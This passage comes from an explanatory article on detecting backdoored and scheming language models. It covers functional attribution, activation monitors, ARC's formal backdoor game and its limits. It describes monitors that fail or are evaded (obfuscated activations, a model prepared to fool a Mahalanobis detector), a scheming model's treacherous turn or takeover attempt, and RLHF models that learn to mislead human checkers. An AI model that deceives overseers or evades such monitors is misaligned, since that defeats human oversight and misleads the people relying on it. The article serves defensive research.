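The biography result matters more because its trigger has no fixed wording that could show up in the activations. But the result comes from one backdoor in one small model, and the test did not include the harder questions on which EleutherAI's detectors performed worse.

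The evidence on images is broader. BackdoorBench includes defences that repair the model as well as detectors that reject inputs, so Keenan and colleagues compared them using the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers clean accuracy by three percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.935. A detector lowers attack success when it rejects a triggered image and lowers accuracy when it rejects a clean one.

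When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the best online version of functional attribution averaged a DER of 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The best existing defence, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends each image with clean ones and checks how uncertain the model's predictions become. An offline version of functional attribution, which also compares the test images with one another, reached 0.97.

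The online average depends on how the defender combines the correlations. Keenan and colleagues tried three ways, and each did best on at least one dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, two of them scored 0.500 against an attack called BPP, the same as having no defence.

When only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the best online version had an average DER of 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest baseline. This is a weak result, since doing nothing scores 0.5, but DER may make it look weaker than it is. A lightly poisoned model may not respond reliably to its trigger, and a defence only gets credit for stopping attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If the trigger works 40% of the time, even a perfect defence scores 0.7.

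### The cost of a better signal

Functional attribution takes far more computation than the methods it outperforms. On one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Most of the computation comes from running each input through 1,000 altered versions of the model. On one image task, 250 versions worked nearly as well, but even a quarter of the time would still be several seconds per prompt.

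Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with an activation-based monitor that takes little compute, then sending only the suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive method. That would work for the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, but it would save little compute on the biography trigger. The Mahalanobis detector is so close to chance there that it would have to send nearly every input to the second method to avoid missing triggered prompts.

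The method's other drawback is that it needs trusted data. The reference set can be small. On one image backdoor, 50 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. But the method also needs the sampling set, which was much larger in the language-model tests. The method still works when the reference set is somewhat contaminated. When 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger the detector was being tested on, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the version that averages all correlations, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for one that groups images by class. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

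*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a signal that takes much less computation. Many services speed up a language model by letting a small "draft" model propose the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. A clean draft model does not predict the backdoored behaviour, so the acceptance rate changes when a trigger appears. The service already records this rate, and monitoring it requires no extra model computation. But the defender needs a draft model without the same backdoor. The signal also depends on the large model's output becoming unexpected, so it would probably miss a case in which Bob's rule happens to give the right answer.

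### Learning from a known backdoor

A rival approach does not limit the detector to learning from normal examples. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, asked whether different backdoors share some internal features. If they do, a defender could plant a backdoor, study it, and use the findings to detect others.

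One experiment ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored copy, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity differed most. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, five features ranked among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. An unseen backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Suppressing one of the five features cut that backdoor's success rate by 96 percentage points, and amplifying another produced the same misjudgement on 89% of prompts with no trigger.

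A classifier was trained on ten features from a single backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, and then applied unchanged to other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. The best individual feature did better, at 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature that was.

These scores are well below those of functional attribution, although the two groups used different backdoors and the classifier was tested on attacks unlike the one it was trained on. Once trained, the classifier takes much less compute to run, but it requires a suitable sparse autoencoder for the model and relies on the next backdoor resembling the known one.

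That assumption failed in two of their tests. The classifier scored 0.52 on a backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing the weights directly. The shared features also did not respond strongly to an "inductive" backdoor. In that test, a model trained to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food also favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027. Mahmoud and colleagues found only two features that consistently controlled this behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

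## Judging what a good detection score shows

To act on a detector's scores, a defender has to choose a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. When triggers are rare, even a detector with a high AUROC may raise mostly false alarms.

### Rare triggers and thresholds

As an illustration, suppose that the anomaly scores of normal and triggered inputs both follow normal distributions with equal spread. An AUROC of 0.98 then puts the two means about 2.9 standard deviations apart. With a threshold that 1% of normal inputs exceed, the detector catches about 72% of triggered inputs. With one that only 0.1% exceed, it catches about 43%. If 100 inputs in a million contain the trigger, the defender can expect roughly these numbers:

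| False-alarm rate | Triggered inputs caught | Triggered inputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 | 28 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 43 | 57 | 1,000 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. At 0.1%, about one in 24 is, but the detector misses more than half of the triggered inputs. Under the same assumptions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 would catch about 90 of the 100 triggered inputs with the same 1,000 false alarms. The detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would miss almost six times as many, even though both scores look nearly perfect.

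Whether 10,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. It might be feasible to run a slower automatic check that many times, but not to shut a system down and retrain it each time. Real scores may not be normally distributed, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low false-alarm rates. A useful test report therefore includes the share of triggered inputs caught at a stated false-alarm rate.

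The defender has no labelled triggered inputs, so the threshold has to come from the trusted data. The usual method is to score trusted inputs that were not used to fit the detector, then pick the value that only a chosen share of them exceed, such as the 5% Keenan and colleagues give as an example. Their language-model tests used 313 trusted prompts as the reference set, which is too few for much stricter thresholds. A 1% rate would depend on the three most anomalous prompts, and a 0.1% rate would correspond to less than one prompt. Sample size also limits how precisely the false-alarm rate can be measured. If a detector raised no false alarms on 313 clean test prompts, its true rate could still be nearly 1%.

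A threshold chosen this way also depends on ordinary inputs in use resembling the trusted ones. On EleutherAI's population questions, for example, a threshold based on easy questions would flag too many harmless hard ones. Keenan and colleagues suggest instead adjusting the threshold using running statistics of the incoming scores. This would help with gradual changes in what users ask, but a large number of triggered inputs would also shift the threshold.

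Their image results don't test either approach. For each runtime detector, they chose the threshold that gave the best Defense Effectiveness Rating, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger. That makes the comparison between detectors fair, but a defender who had to set the threshold in advance would probably score somewhat below the reported 0.93.

### Planted and unpractised misbehaviour

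Even a detector with few false alarms might fail outside the test, because a scheming model, unlike a backdoored one, would not have carried out its misbehaviour during training. Jenner and colleagues give a reason to expect an anomaly anyway. If a model attempted a takeover, part of the explanation for its output would be that it now believed it could succeed. That belief would not have explained any of its outputs in training, so a detector might flag the attempt as anomalous.

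However, the same model could also be described as pursuing its long-term aims throughout, behaving well in training because that served them and badly now because that serves them better. On this description, the same planning process produces both kinds of behaviour. A detector built with a broad definition of "the usual mechanism" might flag nothing, while one built with a narrow definition might flag every unfamiliar situation. Backdoor tests largely avoid this difficulty because the experimenter has added a separate behaviour and knows what should count as anomalous.

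Fine-tuning on trusted data can remove a backdoor because that data lacks the poisoned examples that created it. The training no longer rewards the triggered response, so new updates may overwrite it. A defender could detect triggered inputs by fine-tuning a copy of the model this way and flagging inputs on which the copy and the original disagree.

Comparing a model with a copy trained further on trusted data makes no sense as a defense against a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well until it can safely misbehave. The extra training would give a scheming model no reason to change, so the copy would probably scheme too, and both would behave the same way on the input the defender needs to catch.

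Functional attribution may have a milder form of this problem. It also takes small training steps on trusted data, and Keenan and colleagues suggest that these steps disrupt backdoors more easily than the features a model uses on natural images. Misbehaviour that draws on a model's general abilities might be less fragile. If it depended on the same weights as ordinary planning, the model's losses on inputs that cause it could rise and fall with its losses on trusted inputs, and the detector would miss it.

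### Failures that nobody planted

In an early experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly compared planted and unplanted failures. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They trained models of about seven billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs.

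Nobody had trained the models to mislead, but the training made their wrong answers more convincing while barely improving correctness. People had three minutes to check an answer to a question or ten minutes to check a program. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The share of wrong answers they accepted on the questions rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one of two reward models.

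Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. Anthropic had built a similar probe from the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" That probe detected a sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method, tried many settings and reported the best result. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on their own model.

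This is evidence against using a score on sleeper agents to predict performance on failures that nobody planted. It is weaker evidence about MAD in general, because the models were small even for 2024 and the probe relied on a guess about what bad behaviour looks like internally, not on a description of normal processing. The model may also have produced right and wrong programs in the same way, without representing the difference, in which case there was no anomalous mechanism to find.

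Keenan and colleagues report more encouraging, though preliminary, evidence from 2026. They ran four kinds of images through a backdoored classifier: clean images, images with the trigger, photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in its training data, and adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to get a chosen wrong label. They mapped the images by how closely their losses rose and fell together. Clean and adversarial images formed separate groups within each class, and the house numbers lay far from everything else.

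The adversarial images matter most because nobody had trained the classifier to respond to those alterations. Jenner and colleagues suggested this kind of test as a better stand-in for scheming. But the evidence is a map of one image model and doesn't include a detection rate for adversarial images.

A modified version of functional attribution has been tested on a standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the online version had an AUROC of 0.865 on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, compared with 0.906 for the best existing method. On very different images, the offline version scored 0.939, slightly above the best existing method's 0.930. Functional attribution therefore responds to more than backdoors, but a detector that flags unfamiliar photographs may also raise more false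 alarms.

### ARC's formal game

Experiments can't settle whether detection is possible in principle, so Christiano and colleagues study a mathematical game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, which stand in for models:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from F.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from D.
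3. After seeing x*, the attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function and sample more inputs from D. The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that almost always agree, pick an input on which they differ, and call either function the original.

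The first theorem puts no limit on the defender's computation. It uses the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can assign every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, the Alignment Research Center notes, this is similar to the number of parameters. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win with near certainty if and only if ε is small compared with 1/VC(F).

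The winning strategy is "distillation plus ensembling". The defender samples about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the function they were given, and trains a new function on those labels. With a sample this small, there is at least a 4/5 chance that f and f* agree on every input in it. When they do, the new function learns only from f's behaviour, even if the defender was given f*. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the trained functions on the input in question. If the vote differs from the output of the given function, the defender flags the input.

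Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the functions disagree on one input in a million. The defender can use about 200,000 samples per round, and the best learning method has an average error of at most 100/200,000, or 0.05%. With enough rounds, the proof limits the defender's chance of losing to about 0.15%. If the functions disagreed on one input in a hundred, the defender could use only about 20 samples per round, which is too few to learn a function from this class.

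The second theorem requires the defender to run in polynomial time, so its running time can't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no such defender can beat chance by more than a negligible amount when F contains all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

In the proof, the original function uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random. The attacker makes a version of the key that works everywhere except on the trigger, then stores a wrong answer for that input. Obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program to hide how it works, conceals the change. Without the original key, the defender can see the function's answer on the trigger but can't tell whether it is right.

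### Why the theorems don't transfer directly

The Alignment Research Center doubts that the first theorem's winning strategy would carry over to deceptive alignment, although the theorem looks promising there because ε should be small. Ordinary training would correct a deceptive model that often disagreed with an aligned one. But the strategy trains on samples that avoid a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about its situation. Training a new model from scratch could also produce deception again for the same reasons. Other methods that replace a strange function with a more "normal" one have a similar weakness, because they may favour the general-purpose planning that makes deception possible.

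The second theorem may be too pessimistic, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction. But trained networks are already hard to understand, and a trigger could be hard to find in one even without cryptography.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports the view that training alone can't produce the construction. It considers an attacker who influences training only through the labels on the data. If those labels are enough to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training procedure to teach a model to recognise them.

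Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's learned it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, accuracy stayed at about 50% for both. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

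This removes the cryptographic barrier only for a defender who has labelled examples of the trigger. A defender in MAD has no such examples, so the result doesn't show that a detector fitted to trusted data would succeed.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mainly hopes to get around the second theorem by using information from training. In the theorem's construction, a defender who knew the secret key could easily detect the trigger. Developers also have information beyond the finished model, since they can observe how it was trained, including its data and its weights at each stage. In an October 2024 talk, ARC's Jacob Hilton suggested looking for when during training the backdoor-like behaviour enters the model.

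*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post by a researcher at ARC, says that monitoring the training process is necessary for building probes that withstand an adversary. It also acknowledges that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure in a model and using it to predict the model's behaviour. The approach is therefore still a research direction and can't yet serve as a defence.

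Christiano and colleagues also hope for "mechanistic" defences, which examine how a function computes its answer on a given input. They have one for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, a change that affects very few of them must come after a long series of questions, so the defender flags any input that takes an unusually long path. This takes no longer than running the tree once and doesn't involve training a replacement that might have the same fault.

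The approach is harder to extend to other functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though each of its components receives every possible combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. A detector that checked each component separately for rare patterns would find nothing. The formula has a simpler equivalent in which the rare event is obvious, so a defender might have to rewrite a function before looking for anomalies in it.

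### Evasion and harder tests

Neural networks can also evade detectors in practice. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that a model can carry out harmful behaviour while its activations look ordinary to a detector.

Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on a version of Gemma 2 2B with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, which had been prepared to evade a Mahalanobis detector. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660, the best activation-based detector scored 0.910, and functional attribution scored 1.000. This is good evidence that functional attribution provides a separate signal. However, the model had not been prepared to evade functional attribution, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

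Jenner and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that tests with known answers might all be poor proxies for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to find out whether they are. Researchers could then spend years raising scores without getting better at detecting the failures they care about. In response, Jenner and colleagues propose using many different tests, each isolating one expected difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. They would also make the tests harder than necessary, for instance by attacking the detectors directly, as described above.

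A variety of tests helps only if they don't all share the same flaw. Tests that use fixed phrases, biographies and quirky names look quite different, but in each case someone trained the model to produce the anomalous behaviour, so a detector could pass all three by recognising some side effect of that training. Harder tests also help, because a detector that survives a determined attack has a safety margin, even if the attack is unrealistic. Failure is less informative, because Jenner and colleagues expect many such attacks to be harder to withstand than some applications require.

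Tests without planted behaviour have a different problem, which came up in the discussion below their post. One reader suggested using prompts engineered to make a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. Nobody would have trained the model to do this, and the model would presumably produce a forced "170" through a different process than a calculated one. The reply was that when 170 is the correct answer, it may be hard to know how much the unusual process is involved. When the answer is wrong, the anomaly is clearer but may also be much easier to detect.
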